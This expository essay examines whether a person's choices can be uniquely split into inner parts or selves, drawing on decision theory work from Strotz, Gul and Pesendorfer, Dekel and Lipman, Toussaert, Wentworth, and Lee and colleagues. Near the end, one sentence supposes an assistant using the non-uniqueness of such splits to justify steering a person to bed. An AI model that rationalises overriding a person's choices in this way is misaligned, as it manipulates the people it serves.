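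We can picture the search as coloring dots, one for each choice. We connect choices that no single ranking could explain together, then color the dots so that no connected group has only one color. Liang shows that the smallest number of colors needed equals the smallest number of rankings needed. Our diner's only conflict is between ordering chicken from the short menu and steak from the full one. These two choices need different colors, but each of the other two can have either color, which is part of why several pairs of rankings fit.

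Even a smallest set of rankings would not settle what the parts want. Liang proves that if a set of three or more rankings explains a record, some other set of the same size or smaller explains it too. This holds however long the record is, and even if the person never makes a mistake. The proof takes a dish that one part likes best and another part does not rank last, and moves it to the bottom of the other part's ranking. If the person chooses that dish, the part that likes it best still explains the choice, and if the person chooses something else, the ranking that explained the choice before still does, because the only change was to move a competitor down.

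This move is always possible with three parts. To prevent it, every part would have to rank the favorites of both other parts last. Each part ranks only one dish last, so any two parts would share a favorite. Each would then have to rank its own favorite last, which is impossible. With two parts, the move is possible unless each part's favorite is the other's least favorite.

Unlike Pair 1, Pair 2 meets this condition. Pair 1 becomes Pair 2 if we move chicken to the bottom of the steak-loving part's ranking, and then steak to the bottom of the chicken-loving part's ranking. Pair 2 can therefore explain every choice that Pair 1 can. If the diner ordered frog's legs over chicken, that would refute Pair 1 but not Pair 2.

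Pair 1 rules out more choices, which could count in its favor. Liang proposes counting the distinct choices that a set of rankings allows, and preferring sets that allow fewer. On menus with at least two dishes, Pair 1 allows six choices, Pair 2 allows eight, and the other three pairs each allow more than six. However, Liang uses this method to recover which choices a person's preferences allow, not the preferences themselves. The method favors Pair 1 for being more restrictive, which isn't evidence of how any part of the diner feels about frog's legs.

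A stricter model can sometimes narrow the possible decompositions to one. Kopylov (2019), in *Minimal Rationalizations*, objects that multiple rationales never specify when a part should get its way. In his alternative, the dishes that a person sometimes orders from a menu must be exactly the parts' favorites on that menu. For at least 95 percent of the behaviors that two parts can explain in this way, only one pair works. But this model can't explain our diner, who only ever orders steak from the full menu, because a part that prefers chicken to steak would sometimes have to get its way there too.

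### What a limit on the number of parts buys

With a limit on the number of parts, multiple rationales can be wrong. Suppose someone claims that a diner has at most two parts, and the diner then does the following:

- orders chicken from a menu of chicken, steak and frog's legs
- orders steak when the menu also has duck
- orders frog's legs when the menu has trout instead of duck

All three dishes the diner ordered were available at each dinner, so no single ranking can explain any two of the orders. The diner therefore needs at least three parts, and three dinners were enough to refute the claim that two suffice. If only three dishes existed, two parts could explain any behavior, so nothing the diner ordered could refute that claim.

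A limit on the number of rankings can come from a theory of the mind, but it can also come from accepting that people make mistakes. Liang gives an example with ten main dishes, in which customers mostly choose the dish that is easiest to cook, or the hardest if frog's legs are on the menu, but occasionally make mistakes. One ranking explains 47 percent of their choices, two explain 93 percent, and a third adds only 3 percentage points. Explaining every choice takes six rankings, but most of these describe mistakes as if they were preferences.

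The number of rankings this method produces depends on how often the analyst thinks people make mistakes. Liang applies it to a record of milk purchases by 500 Danish households, treating the households together as one chooser. One ranking leaves 179 purchases unexplained, two leave 79, and five explain them all. An analyst who expects mistakes about 5 percent of the time would settle on three rankings, while one who believes that nobody makes mistakes would need all five for the same purchases.

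Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about the number of selves. Researchers can simply count the members of a family choosing a restaurant together. For one diner, a psychologist or neuroscientist would have to provide the number, using evidence other than the diner's orders. Even if this evidence showed that the diner had exactly two selves, all five pairs in the table would still be possible.

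## A dieter who avoids the dessert menu: selves in time or faculties at once

A dieter who asks the waiter not to bring the dessert menu is choosing between menus, whereas the diner who switched from chicken to steak only chose from them. Economists have hoped that choices between menus would reveal more about a person's parts. Someone with a single fixed ranking who already knows what the kitchen serves has no reason to refuse a menu, since they could see the cake and not order it. The refusal therefore suggests a conflict, but there are two possible explanations. The dieter may expect to be a different self by dessert, one who will order the cake, which suggests a temporal split. Or the dieter may expect to resist, but only with an effort that they could avoid by never seeing the cake, which suggests a faculty split.

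### A later self who orders the cake

The idea of a later self comes from Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which opens with Ulysses telling his sailors to tie him up and ignore him if he begs for release. Strotz studied people who care less about a pleasure the further away it is. He proved that such a person will keep to a plan only if the weight they give a future pleasure shrinks by the same proportion with each extra day of delay.

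Suppose instead that a dieter counts whatever happens now in full and everything later at half. Cake at dinner brings 6 units of pleasure, followed by 10 units of regret the next day. At breakfast, both are in the future and count as 3 and 5, so the dieter plans to skip the cake. At dinner, the pleasure counts as 6 and the regret still as 5, so the dieter eats it. The dieter learned nothing in between and likes cake as much as before, but Strotz described someone in this position as "a different person with a new discount function".

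According to Strotz, people who know this about themselves have two strategies. They can precommit by removing an option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz had his academic salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest. Alternatively, they can plan consistently by choosing the best plan that they will actually follow. For example, a dieter who can't avoid the cake might skip the bread.

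In the simplest version of Strotz's model, the later self picks the dish it likes best, and the earlier self judges the menu by that dish. If *u* is the earlier self's utility and *w* the later self's, then:

value of a menu = *u* of the dish with the highest *w*

If two dishes tie for the highest *w*, the later self takes the one that the earlier self prefers.

### One chooser who pays to resist

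Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, begin with someone who wants a vegetarian lunch in the morning but will crave a hamburger at noon. This person might go to a vegetarian restaurant, or might go to an ordinary one and resist the hamburger. Strotz's later self never resists anything, because it simply takes what it likes best. Gul and Pesendorfer proposed a different formula:

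value of a menu = highest *u* + *v* on the menu − highest *v* on the menu

Here *u* is how good a dish is for someone who has no other option, and *v* is how tempting it is. At the table, the person chooses the dish with the highest *u* + *v*. The effort of resisting is the difference in *v* between the most tempting dish and the one the person chooses.

Suppose that *u* is 10 for salad and 4 for cake, and that *v* is 0 for salad and 3 for cake. When a café offers both, *u* + *v* is 10 for salad and 7 for cake, so the dieter orders salad. This menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7. A menu with only salad is worth 10, and one with only cake is worth 4. The dieter would therefore pay to remove the cake from the menu, despite never ordering it.

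Gul and Pesendorfer emphasize that this person's preferences don't change between morning and noon, and they treat *v* as an urge, so their model has one chooser. But the same formula describes two coexisting parts equally well, if *u* and *v* are the parts' preferences and the person picks the option with the highest total.

The effort model can also reproduce the behavior of a later self who always gives in. If the cake is three times as tempting, *u* + *v* is 13 for cake and 10 for salad, so the dieter eats the cake because resisting would take more effort than it is worth. The menu is then worth 13 − 9 = 4. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), Gul and Pesendorfer report that in finite settings their approach covers all the behavior that models of changing preferences generate.

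The main assumption behind the formula is that combining two menus never produces one that is better than both or worse than both. This excludes people who want to keep their options open because they don't yet know what they will feel like eating. It also excludes people who would rather be offered only cake than choose it over salad and feel guilty.

### Planners, doers and short-lived selves

Other economists combined the two approaches. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Thaler and Shefrin (1977) reworked Strotz's model to include ways for people to control themselves. In the version published in 1981, they described a person at any one time as both a farsighted planner and a shortsighted doer. They compared the two to a firm's owners and managers, whose interests also conflict, and argued that people and firms use the same techniques to limit the damage from such conflicts. The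 Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed this work among Thaler's contributions when he won the Nobel prize in economics.

The planner and the doer coexist, so this is a faculty split. Levine and Fudenberg combine both kinds of split in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006). Their model has a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which cares only about its own moment. The long-run self can change what the short-run selves do, at some loss of utility. The short-run selves follow one another in time, but the long-run self coexists with each of them. The basic version of the model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's assumptions, but Levine and Fudenberg argue for relaxing them because people find temptation harder to resist when their minds are occupied.

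Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, argues that three decades of evidence favor a model of two systems in conflict at the same time over a model of successive selves playing a game. Shefrin objects that each successive self deliberates like a rational economist, which leaves out fast and automatic thinking. This is a fair criticism of how economists usually model the later self, though it comes from one of the inventors of the two-system model. But a model of successive selves could also make the later self impulsive.

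### Two dieters who agree about every menu

Strotz's model becomes more realistic if the dieter isn't sure how strong the craving will be. Suppose the later self chooses the dish with the highest *v* + *A*·*u*, where *A* is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The later self mostly follows the craving when *A* is low and chooses more sensibly when *A* is high.

With the same numbers as before, salad scores 10*A* and cake scores 3 + 4*A*. Salad scores higher when *A* is above 0.5, which happens half the time. The menu is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, as in the effort model.

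The match isn't a coincidence of having two dishes. Let Ruth be a dieter who fits the effort model and Sam one who fits the random-later-self model, and add a fruit tart with a *u* of 9 and a *v* of 2:

| Menu | Value to both | What Ruth eats | What Sam eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | salad | salad |
| Cake | 4 | cake | cake |
| Salad, cake | 7 | salad, at an effort of 3 | salad or cake, half the time each |
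| Salad, tart | 9 | tart | tart |
| Salad, tart, cake | 8 | tart, at an effort of 1 | tart four times in five, otherwise cake |

Ruth and Sam would choose the same café every morning and would pay the same amount to have the cake removed. Their choices between gambles don't distinguish them either. Suppose a caterer sells sealed boxes that contain salad with some known probability and cake otherwise. Both would choose a box over the café that serves both salad and cake if the chance of salad is more than half, and the café if it is less. But Ruth always eats salad at that café and suffers for it, while Sam eats cake half the time without any strain.

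### Dekel and Lipman's theorem

Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, proved that every dieter like Ruth has a counterpart like Sam. For any values of *u* and *v*, some person with random later selves ranks all menus the same way as the person who makes an effort. The short proof begins by defining *H*(*A*), for any menu, as the highest score *v* + *A*·*u* of any dish on it.

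1. When *A* is 0, *H* is the highest *v* on the menu. When *A* is 1, it is the highest *u* + *v*. The effort model's value for the menu is therefore *H*(1) − *H*(0).
2. As *A* increases, *H* rises at a rate equal to the *u* of whichever dish has the highest score, since *u* is what *A* multiplies.
3. When another dish takes the lead, the two scores are equal at that moment, so *H* doesn't jump.
4. The total rise from *A* = 0 to *A* = 1 is therefore the average *u* of the leading dish. This is also what the menu is worth to someone whose later self has a random *A*.

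For salad and cake, *H* starts at 3, with cake ahead. It rises at a rate of 4 until it reaches 5 at *A* = 0.5, where salad ties with cake, and then at a rate of 10 until it reaches 10, for a total rise of 7. Dekel and Lipman took this argument from auction theory, where *A* is how much a bidder values an object and *u* is the bidder's chance of getting it.

The reverse isn't always true, because some models with later selves have no effort-cost equivalent. Suppose Sam knows that his later self will be indifferent between salad and cake and will take the salad. If the baker improves the icing slightly, the later self takes the cake, and the value of the menu drops from 10 to 4. Effort costs change gradually, so no effort model can produce this drop. Dekel and Lipman showed that a model with random later selves has an effort-cost equivalent exactly when the strength of temptation varies smoothly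 enough, provided the effort model's temptations can also be random.

That last condition matters because rankings of menus can refute an effort model with fixed temptations. *Costly Self Control vs. Overwhelming Temptation* (Dekel and Lipman, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers broccoli alone to broccoli with either chocolate or potato chips, and likes a menu with all three least. With fixed temptations, the effort of resisting depends only on the most tempting item. If adding chips makes the menu with chocolate worse, chips must be more tempting than chocolate, but then adding chocolate to the menu with chips should make no difference. An effort model can fit this ranking if the person craves chocolate on some days and chips on others.

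### Unique within one family

If we already know that Sam has random later selves, we can learn a lot about them from how he ranks menus. Salad is worth 10 to him, cake 4 and the choice between them 7, so his later self must eat cake half the time. Dekel and Lipman proved more generally that if a person has random later selves, the person's rankings of all menus, including menus of lotteries, determine how likely the later self is to have any given preference.

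Effort models with random temptations are not unique in this way. A third dieter, Nina, is never tempted by salad but finds cake more tempting on some days than on others. On a quarter of days cake has a *v* of 12, so she eats it, and the menu is worth 16 − 12 = 4. On the other days cake has a *v* of 2, so she eats salad, and the menu is worth 10 − 2 = 8. The average is 7 again. With suitable numbers for the tart, Nina agrees with Ruth and Sam about every menu in the table.

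We can construct infinitely many dieters like Nina by dividing the range of *A* into pieces and giving each piece its own temptation. Some eat cake almost half the time and make almost no effort, so they are nearly indistinguishable from Sam even at dinner.

The uniqueness proof for Sam's model, like the one for dual-system choice, only compares models of a single form, so it gives no evidence for preferring Sam's model to Ruth's or Nina's.

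Other temporal splits also fit. Dekel and Lipman mention earlier work by Kalyan Chatterjee and Vijay Krishna in which either a tempted self or an untempted self chooses, with a probability that depends on the menu. To match the values in the table, the tempted self must choose half the time when the menu has salad and cake, but only a third of the time when it also has the tart. It is odd that adding the tart changes the probability, since the untempted self orders salad and the tempted self orders cake. Dekel and Lipman find such probabilities hard to interpret in general. That is a reason to prefer their own version, but it isn't evidence about which selves were present when the dieter ordered.

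### Watching what the dieters eat

Watching Ruth and Sam at dinner is not enough to tell them apart, since someone who always orders salad may be resisting cake or may simply not want any. But Dekel and Lipman proved that observing which menus people choose, as well as what they order, can separate the two models. If two people rank single dishes the same way and eat the same things from every menu, but one makes an effort to resist and the other has random later selves, the one who makes an effort wants commitment more, because it removes the effort of resisting as well as the risk of giving in.

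This test assumes that people correctly predict their own behavior. Suppose Sam expects to eat cake half the time but always orders salad. He then chooses the same menus as Ruth and the same dishes from them. An observer could describe the same dieter as resisting temptation with effort or as being too pessimistic about a sensible later self.

Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, shows that self-control costs can account for choices that look pessimistic, but not for choices that look too optimistic. Le Yaouanq also measured how well people predict themselves, using forgetfulness instead of temptation. Participants could win a prize on each of ten days if they remembered to log in to a website. Beforehand, Le Yaouanq found the fixed chance of winning that each participant considered as good as relying on their own memory, and later compared it with how often they logged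 in. Fifty-six percent of participants had been too optimistic, 29 percent about right and 15 percent too pessimistic. Forgetting a login may differ from giving in to temptation, but because so many forecasts were wrong, a test of temptation should also ask people what they expect to do.

### A story that subjects could pay not to read

In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) collected all three kinds of evidence from 120 subjects at New York University. Each subject wrote down a strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter then opened it in front of everyone and looked surprised, but did not read it aloud.

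Subjects next had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments over 45 minutes, they had to report the last number they had seen, and each correct answer could earn $2. Anyone who read the story during the task could be paid for only four of the five answers. Subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access at the lower pay, and the option to decide during the task.

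Normally, people who want to avoid a temptation succeed in avoiding it, so nobody finds out whether they would have resisted. Toussaert got around this with a lottery. Subjects had a 50 percent chance of receiving the option to decide, regardless of their ranking. In the remaining cases, their ranking only changed the odds, so even those who wanted no access might have to face the choice.

Of the 120 subjects, 43 (36 percent) ranked the menus as Ruth and Sam would, with no access first, the option to decide second and certain access last. Random answers would have produced 8 percent. Toussaert also asked how many cents subjects would give up, or how many extra minutes they would work, to get a menu they had ranked higher. Counting subjects who would do neither as indifferent reduced the group to 23 percent. Only three subjects gave the ranking expected if a later self is certain to give in,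 with no access first and the other two menus tied.

To measure expectations, Toussaert paid subjects for correctly guessing what someone with the same ranking would do if given the choice. Only one of the 43 guessed that the other person would read the story. The lottery gave 27 of the 43 the option to decide, and one of them read it. Of the 60 other subjects who had this option, 15 read it. So most of the people who wanted the story out of reach correctly expected to resist it.

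Most of them therefore look more like Ruth than like Sam, but a small risk of giving in could still explain their choices. On average, the 43 would pay about 14 cents to remove the option, which is the expected loss from a 7 percent chance of losing $2. Differences in how much people would pay are better evidence. Those interested in the story would pay 20 cents on average and the others 7 cents, as the effort model predicts. Those who thought they might read it would pay no more than those who were nearly sure they wouldn't. With only 43 people, though, neither comparison is very secure.

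Having the option also seems to have made subjects worse at the task. Among those who could decide, 32 percent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 52 percent of those without access. After Toussaert adjusted for differences in their rankings, the gap was still about 19 percentage points, but only marginally significant. This suggests that resisting the story took attention, but it doesn't show that the subjects had two faculties. A single self who wants to earn $10 might remove a distraction for the same reason that someone closes a window to block traffic noise.

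Other temptations may work differently. The experiment took less than two hours, and Toussaert suggests that changing preferences may matter more when there are long delays and more surprises. Not everyone wanted fewer options either, as 41 subjects ranked the option to decide above both alternatives. The lecture notes *Temptation and Self Control* conclude that there is arguably little evidence of demand for commitment outside the laboratory. Strotz's explanation is that people who are unsure what they will want also pay to keep their options open. A dieter who accepts the dessert menu may therefore be just as conflicted as one who refuses it.

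### Helping Ruth and helping Sam

Removing the cake is worth 3 to both Ruth and Sam. But a friend at the café who talked them into ordering salad would help only Sam, since Ruth orders salad anyway. A doctor who read their food diaries would worry only about Sam.

Taxes also affect them differently. Suppose a tax reduces the *u* of cake from 4 to 3 without making it any less tempting. Ruth still eats salad with an effort of 3. Sam's chance of eating cake falls from 50 percent to about 43 percent, but by his own earlier standards he is no better off, because the cake is now worth less to him when he eats it, and the menu is still worth 7.

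Toussaert makes a similar point about smoking bans. If ex-smokers have to make an effort not to smoke, a ban in public places could help both them and people still trying to quit. An official who measures only how much people smoke would miss the benefit to ex-smokers. A tax would do little for ex-smokers who already resist, because it works by changing what people consume.

### Why the dieter at breakfast should decide

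All of these calculations measure success by *u*, the dieter's preferences at breakfast. Sam's later self chooses cake because it prefers cake, but we give that preference no weight when we calculate the menu's value. We could instead say that removing the cake helps his breakfast self and harms his later one.

Gul and Pesendorfer point out that the two models lead to different conclusions about removing an option. With Strotz's successive selves, a change is a clear improvement only if every self gains, so removing an option can never be one. Removing a temptation is an unambiguous gain for a single chooser, but only if *v* is treated as an urge rather than as what a part of the person wants. If Ruth has an appetite with preferences of its own, removing the cake leaves that appetite worse off.

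A similar disagreement arises over pensions. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* shows that a saver who seems to keep changing their mind behaves the same way as a saver with consistent preferences. Judged by those consistent preferences, a public pension with a negative return can't make the saver better off. Someone who sides with an earlier self that wanted to save more might disagree, even though both judgments are based on the same behavior.

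Strotz doubted that respecting a person's own choices has a clear meaning in such cases, since the person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the estate for a year, then dies, and the next oldest takes over. Each brother in charge would like to bind the next one, but it's hard to see what gives him the right to do so.

He did suggest letting people bind themselves if the commitment started a couple of years later. A person can be trusted to divide their money between two distant years, because neither is close enough to tempt them. This reasoning supports the earlier self because that self is impartial, not just because it comes first. The dieter at breakfast might claim the same impartiality between tonight's pleasure and tomorrow's regret, but they also aren't hungry, and may set rules without appreciating how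 hard they will be to follow.

A preference doesn't deserve authority just because the person formed it calmly, either. Someone with an eating disorder may calmly decide at breakfast to eat almost nothing all day, then be hungry enough by evening to want a proper meal. In the formulas, the breakfast decision would count as *u* and the hunger as temptation, but a good friend would encourage the person to eat.

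## Three plans for an evening: different committees, the same behavior

The dieter who avoids the dessert menu knows which dinner they want, but other people are torn and have no preference between their options. Suppose someone can spend a free evening working, seeing friends or going to bed early, and won't switch from whichever plan they have already made. If they planned to work, they turn down an invitation from friends, but if they planned to see friends, they won't cancel to work.

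This person won't switch plans in either direction, whereas someone who is indifferent between two plans will switch back and forth as long as doing so has no downside. Economists call a person's preferences *incomplete* when the person neither ranks two options nor regards them as equally good.

### A committee whose members have vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, proposed modeling incomplete preferences as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. His example is someone who prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain, and likes both toppings together best, but who won't trade one topping for the other when they have only one. This person acts like a committee of two, one who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms. Both agree to add a topping, but each vetoes losing their own.

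Wentworth was responding to a standard argument that sensible agents must act as if they maximize a single utility function, because anyone who doesn't can be exploited. For example, a person who pays a little to swap work for friends, then friends for sleep, then sleep for work, ends up with the original plan and less money. But someone who refuses every swap can't lose money this way. Wentworth argues that whenever preferences contain no such cycle, some committee with vetoes can reproduce them.

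To build the committee, we score the options on several scales, so that the person prefers one option to another exactly when the first scores higher on every scale. Each scale is one member's utility. Mathematicians call the smallest number of scales needed the *order dimension*. It is two for the three evening plans, because a one-member committee would accept any swap that raised its score.

At least two committees of this size fit:

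| Committee | One member's ranking | The other member's ranking | Nobody's favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | work, friends, sleep | sleep, friends, work | friends |
| Second | friends, work, sleep | sleep, work, friends | work |

In each committee, the two members rank the plans in opposite orders, so whenever one wants to swap, the other vetoes it. Both committees therefore keep whatever plan they have.

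The difference matters if the person has no plan yet and asks a roommate to choose. A roommate who wants to avoid giving any part its least favorite evening should suggest friends if the first committee describes the person correctly, and work if the second does. The roommate can't tell which one does from the person's refusals.

A third committee of two, in which sleep is the compromise, also fits the behavior, and so do larger committees. One larger committee has three members, who rank the plans work-friends-sleep, friends-sleep-work and sleep-work-friends. Each plan is some member's favorite, and every possible swap still meets a veto. In all, 39 sets of strict rankings fit the same refusals.

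The person may also have no committee, and may instead dislike changing plans or not have thought about which evening they would enjoy most. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, mentions research that traces incomplete preferences to status quo bias, a tendency to stick with what one already has.

Wentworth thinks the committee is a good model of people because their choices often depend on how they reached their current situation. Someone might prefer New York to Boston if they came from Washington, but Boston to New York if they came from Philadelphia. He expects a complete scan of a human brain would be more likely to reveal several negotiating optimizers than a single one, though he suspects neither picture is complete. This prediction doesn't follow from the argument about swaps, which proves only that a committee could produce the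 behavior.

### Members who make deals

Wentworth later decided he had been wrong about exploitation. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a coauthor argue that committee members with vetoes can often do better by making a deal, and that the deal makes them act like a single agent.

Suppose the person's work is usually unpaid, but their boss sometimes offers overtime pay. One member of the committee ranks overtime first, then unpaid work, then friends. The other ranks friends first, then overtime, then unpaid work. Both prefer overtime to unpaid work, but they disagree when the choice involves friends, and neither will give way.

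Over 100 evenings, the person plans unpaid work for 50 and time with friends for the other 50. Friends call with an invitation on 20 of the evenings planned for work, and the boss offers overtime on 40 of the evenings planned with friends. With both vetoes in place, the person turns down every offer and spends 50 evenings on unpaid work and 50 with friends.

Suppose the first member agrees to stop vetoing the invitations. In return, the members toss a coin once, and if it lands heads, the second member stops vetoing overtime. On average, the person now spends 30 evenings on unpaid work, 50 with friends and 20 on overtime. The person sees friends as often as before, but 20 evenings of unpaid work have become overtime, so both members are better off.

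If the coin lands heads, the person now ranks overtime above friends and friends above unpaid work, as a single self might. So a person who keeps refusing such swaps either has no inner committee or has one whose members can't make deals.

This argument doesn't apply to the original three plans, because it requires one option that every member prefers to another, plus a third that the person can't rank against either. With only work, friends and sleep, the members don't agree about any pair, so they have nothing to gain from a deal. Wentworth and his coauthor describe such a person as having only one part, a utility maximizer who values all three plans equally and needs a small inducement to switch.

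The argument also depends on members judging each swap separately. The post acknowledges that it is strange for them to be shortsighted about swaps but farsighted about contracts. A person who looks ahead may not need a contract. If they know the boss will offer overtime to anyone who has plans with friends, they can accept a friend's invitation instead of doing unpaid work, then swap it for overtime. They get the benefit of the contract without deciding whether they prefer friends to overtime.

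### What gambles reveal

Offering the person gambles can distinguish between some committees. Suppose the members value the plans as follows, and judge a gamble by its average value:

| Committee | Member | Work | Friends | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | favors work | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| First | favors sleep | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Second | favors friends | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | favors sleep | 7 | 0 | 10 |

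The person has decided to toss a coin to choose between work and sleep when someone invites them to see friends instead. In the first committee, each member values the coin toss at 5 and seeing friends at 7, so both accept. In the second, the member who favors sleep values the coin toss at 8.5 and seeing friends at 0, so that member vetoes the swap. If we already know that one of these two committees is right, we can tell which one from the person's response to this invitation.

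*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proves that if a person's preferences over gambles satisfy the usual conditions for expected utility except completeness, some set of utility functions represents them. The person prefers one gamble to another when every function in the set gives it at least as high an average utility and at least one gives it a higher average. These functions are the members of a veto committee, and the set is unique in a particular sense.

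Leonetti explains that any two sets of utility functions that represent the same preferences must generate the same closed convex cone. In the evening example, two committees with the same preferences produce the same collection of utility functions once we include every function we can make by adding members' utilities, multiplying them by positive numbers and adding constants. The preferences determine this collection, but not which of its functions belong to the committee.

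For example, we can add to the first committee a third member whose value for each plan is the sum of the other two members' values. This member values friends at 14, and work and sleep at 10 each. The new member never vetoes anything that both others accept, so the person's choices between gambles stay the same. But friends, which used to be nobody's favorite, is the new member's favorite.

We could rule out this extra member by insisting on the smallest committee, and in this example that would leave only the original two, apart from changes of scale. But it doesn't work for everyone. Consider someone who refuses every swap, even between gambles. Two members are not enough to explain this, but either of these committees of three is:

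- One member values work at 2, friends at 1 and sleep at 0. Another values friends at 2, sleep at 1 and work at 0. The third values sleep at 2, work at 1 and friends at 0.
- One member values work at 2, sleep at 1 and friends at 0. Another values friends at 2, work at 1 and sleep at 0. The third values sleep at 2, friends at 1 and work at 0.

In both committees, the members' values for any plan add up to 3, so a swap that benefits one member must hurt another, and the committee vetoes every swap. The member who likes friends best prefers sleep to work in the first committee and work to sleep in the second. We could not find out which committee is right by offering the person any gamble over the plans.

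### Parts that pool their probabilities

Now suppose the person instead chooses afresh each evening, working with probability 0.5, seeing friends with probability 0.3 and going to bed early with probability 0.2. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) offer a way to divide such a person into parts. They describe every agent, whether a whole person or a part, by the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favors more.

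The parts combine by *logarithmic pooling*. For each plan, we raise each part's probability to the power of that part's weight and multiply the results. We then rescale the totals so that they add up to 1:

person's probability of a plan = (*P*₁^β₁ × *P*₂^β₂ × …) ÷ *Z*

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the parts assign to the plan, β₁ and β₂ are their weights, which add up to 1, and *Z* is the sum of the products over all the plans. With two equally weighted parts, we multiply their probabilities for each plan, take the square root and divide by *Z*.

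It is easy to find parts that fit. We can start with the person's own probabilities and change them in opposite directions for the two parts:

1. For one part, double the probability of work and halve that of sleep. This gives 1, 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.714, 0.214 and 0.071 after rescaling.
2. For the other, halve work and double sleep. This gives 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4, or 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421 after rescaling.

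When we multiply the two lists together, the doubling and halving cancel out. The square roots of the products are 0.434, 0.260 and 0.173, which rescale to the person's own probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

We could just as well change friends and sleep instead. If one part has three times the probability of friends and a third of the probability of sleep, and the other part has the reverse, these changes also cancel out. This gives a second split:

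| | Work | Friends | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First split, one part | 0.714 | 0.214 | 0.071 |
| First split, other part | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 |
| Second split, one part | 0.341 | 0.614 | 0.045 |
| Second split, other part | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.500 |

The parts in each split rank the plans the same way as the members of the corresponding veto committee. Friends is again no part's favorite in the first split. In the second, no part likes work best, even though the person spends half their evenings on it.

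Taking away a plan doesn't help distinguish the splits. If the person's friends are out of town and each part keeps the same relative preference between work and sleep, both splits predict the person will work five times out of seven.

Changing the parts' weights would help tell the two splits apart. Suppose that coffee halves the weight of the part that favors sleep, from 1/2 to 1/4. Under the first split, the person would then work on 62 percent of evenings and see friends on 26 percent. Under the second, they would work on 44 percent and see friends on 46 percent. But this test works only if we know that coffee changes the weights and not the parts. Otherwise, someone could defend the split that predicted wrongly by saying that coffee also changed how much each part likes going out.

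The rule is an assumption too. Lee and colleagues chose it partly because it amounts to averaging the parts' utilities, if a part's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. It also suits neural networks, many of which add up scores in their final layer and convert the totals into probabilities in the same way. An alternative, linear pooling, averages the probabilities directly, as if the person drew lots each evening to decide which part was in charge. Under that rule, the parts in the first split would produce a person who works 49 percent of the time, sees friends 27 percent and sleeps 25 percent.

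### Any number of parts, some of them chosen in advance

Two theorems from the same paper show how little the person's choices restrict the parts. Theorem 11 shows that any agent that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be the logarithmic pool of any number of parts, from two up, all different from one another and from the whole. This holds for any choice of weights, as long as at least two parts have nonzero weight.

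The proof generalizes the cancellation used above. We choose all but one of the parts freely, then design the last one to cancel the others' errors.

By Theorem 12, we can choose any parts in advance and still recover the person's behavior by adding at least two more, provided that each part we chose gives every plan some chance. For example, suppose we choose a part that goes to bed early on 98 percent of evenings and divides the rest equally between work and friends. We then add a part that chooses uniformly at random and another that works on about 82 percent of evenings, sees friends on about 18 percent and almost never goes to bed early. With equal weights, these three parts again pool to 0.5 for work, 0.3 for friends and 0.2 for going to bed early.

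We can even give nearly all the weight to the part we insist on, if the compensating part is extreme enough. An assistant that wanted to justify sending this person to bed could therefore always point to a part that wants to go.

The person's behavior does rule out some parts. A part with any weight can veto a plan by giving it a probability of exactly zero, because the parts' probabilities are multiplied together. Since this person sometimes goes to bed early, every part with any weight must give that plan a probability above zero, though one in a million is enough.

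### Requiring every part to benefit

Lee and colleagues also study a requirement that many of these decompositions fail, which is that every part should gain by belonging to the whole. They measure a part's satisfaction with an outcome by the logarithm of the probability that the part assigns to it. A part gains if its average satisfaction is higher when the whole person chooses than when it chooses alone:

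gain = average of log *P*ᵢ when the person chooses − average of log *P*ᵢ when the part chooses

In the first split, the part that favors work has an average satisfaction of −0.76 when it chooses alone and −1.16 when the person chooses, so it is worse off as part of the person. The other three parts in the table are also worse off, so both splits fail.

The requirement is sometimes impossible to meet. Lee and colleagues prove that two different parts can't both gain when there are only two possible outcomes. So someone whose only choice is between getting up and staying in bed, like the sleeper with the alarm clock, has no split that meets the requirement. Under linear pooling, the parts can't all gain, however many outcomes there are.

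With logarithmic pooling and at least three outcomes, every part can gain in some cases. The construction in the paper uses parts that agree about what they want most but have different minor wishes. Suppose a person works on 98 percent of evenings and spends 1 percent with friends and 1 percent going to bed early. We can divide this person into two equally weighted parts:

- One part would work on 91 percent of evenings and see friends on 9 percent, and would almost never go to bed early.
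- The other would work on 91 percent and go to bed early on 9 percent, and would almost never see friends.

Each part opposes the other's minor wish, so together they work more often than either would alone. Each part's average satisfaction rises from −0.32 to −0.19. By this measure, a part is most satisfied when the person always does what that part considers most likely, so the first part benefits even though it sees friends much less often than it would have chosen to.

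Even for this person, more than one decomposition meets the requirement. We could strengthen the minor wishes so that the first part would see friends on 17 percent of evenings and the second would go to bed early on 17 percent, and the person's behavior would stay the same while both parts still gained. Any split that meets the requirement has infinitely many others close to it that also do. Lee and colleagues prove that a part's gain changes gradually as the part changes, so we can slightly adjust two parts in opposite directions without turning either gain into a loss.

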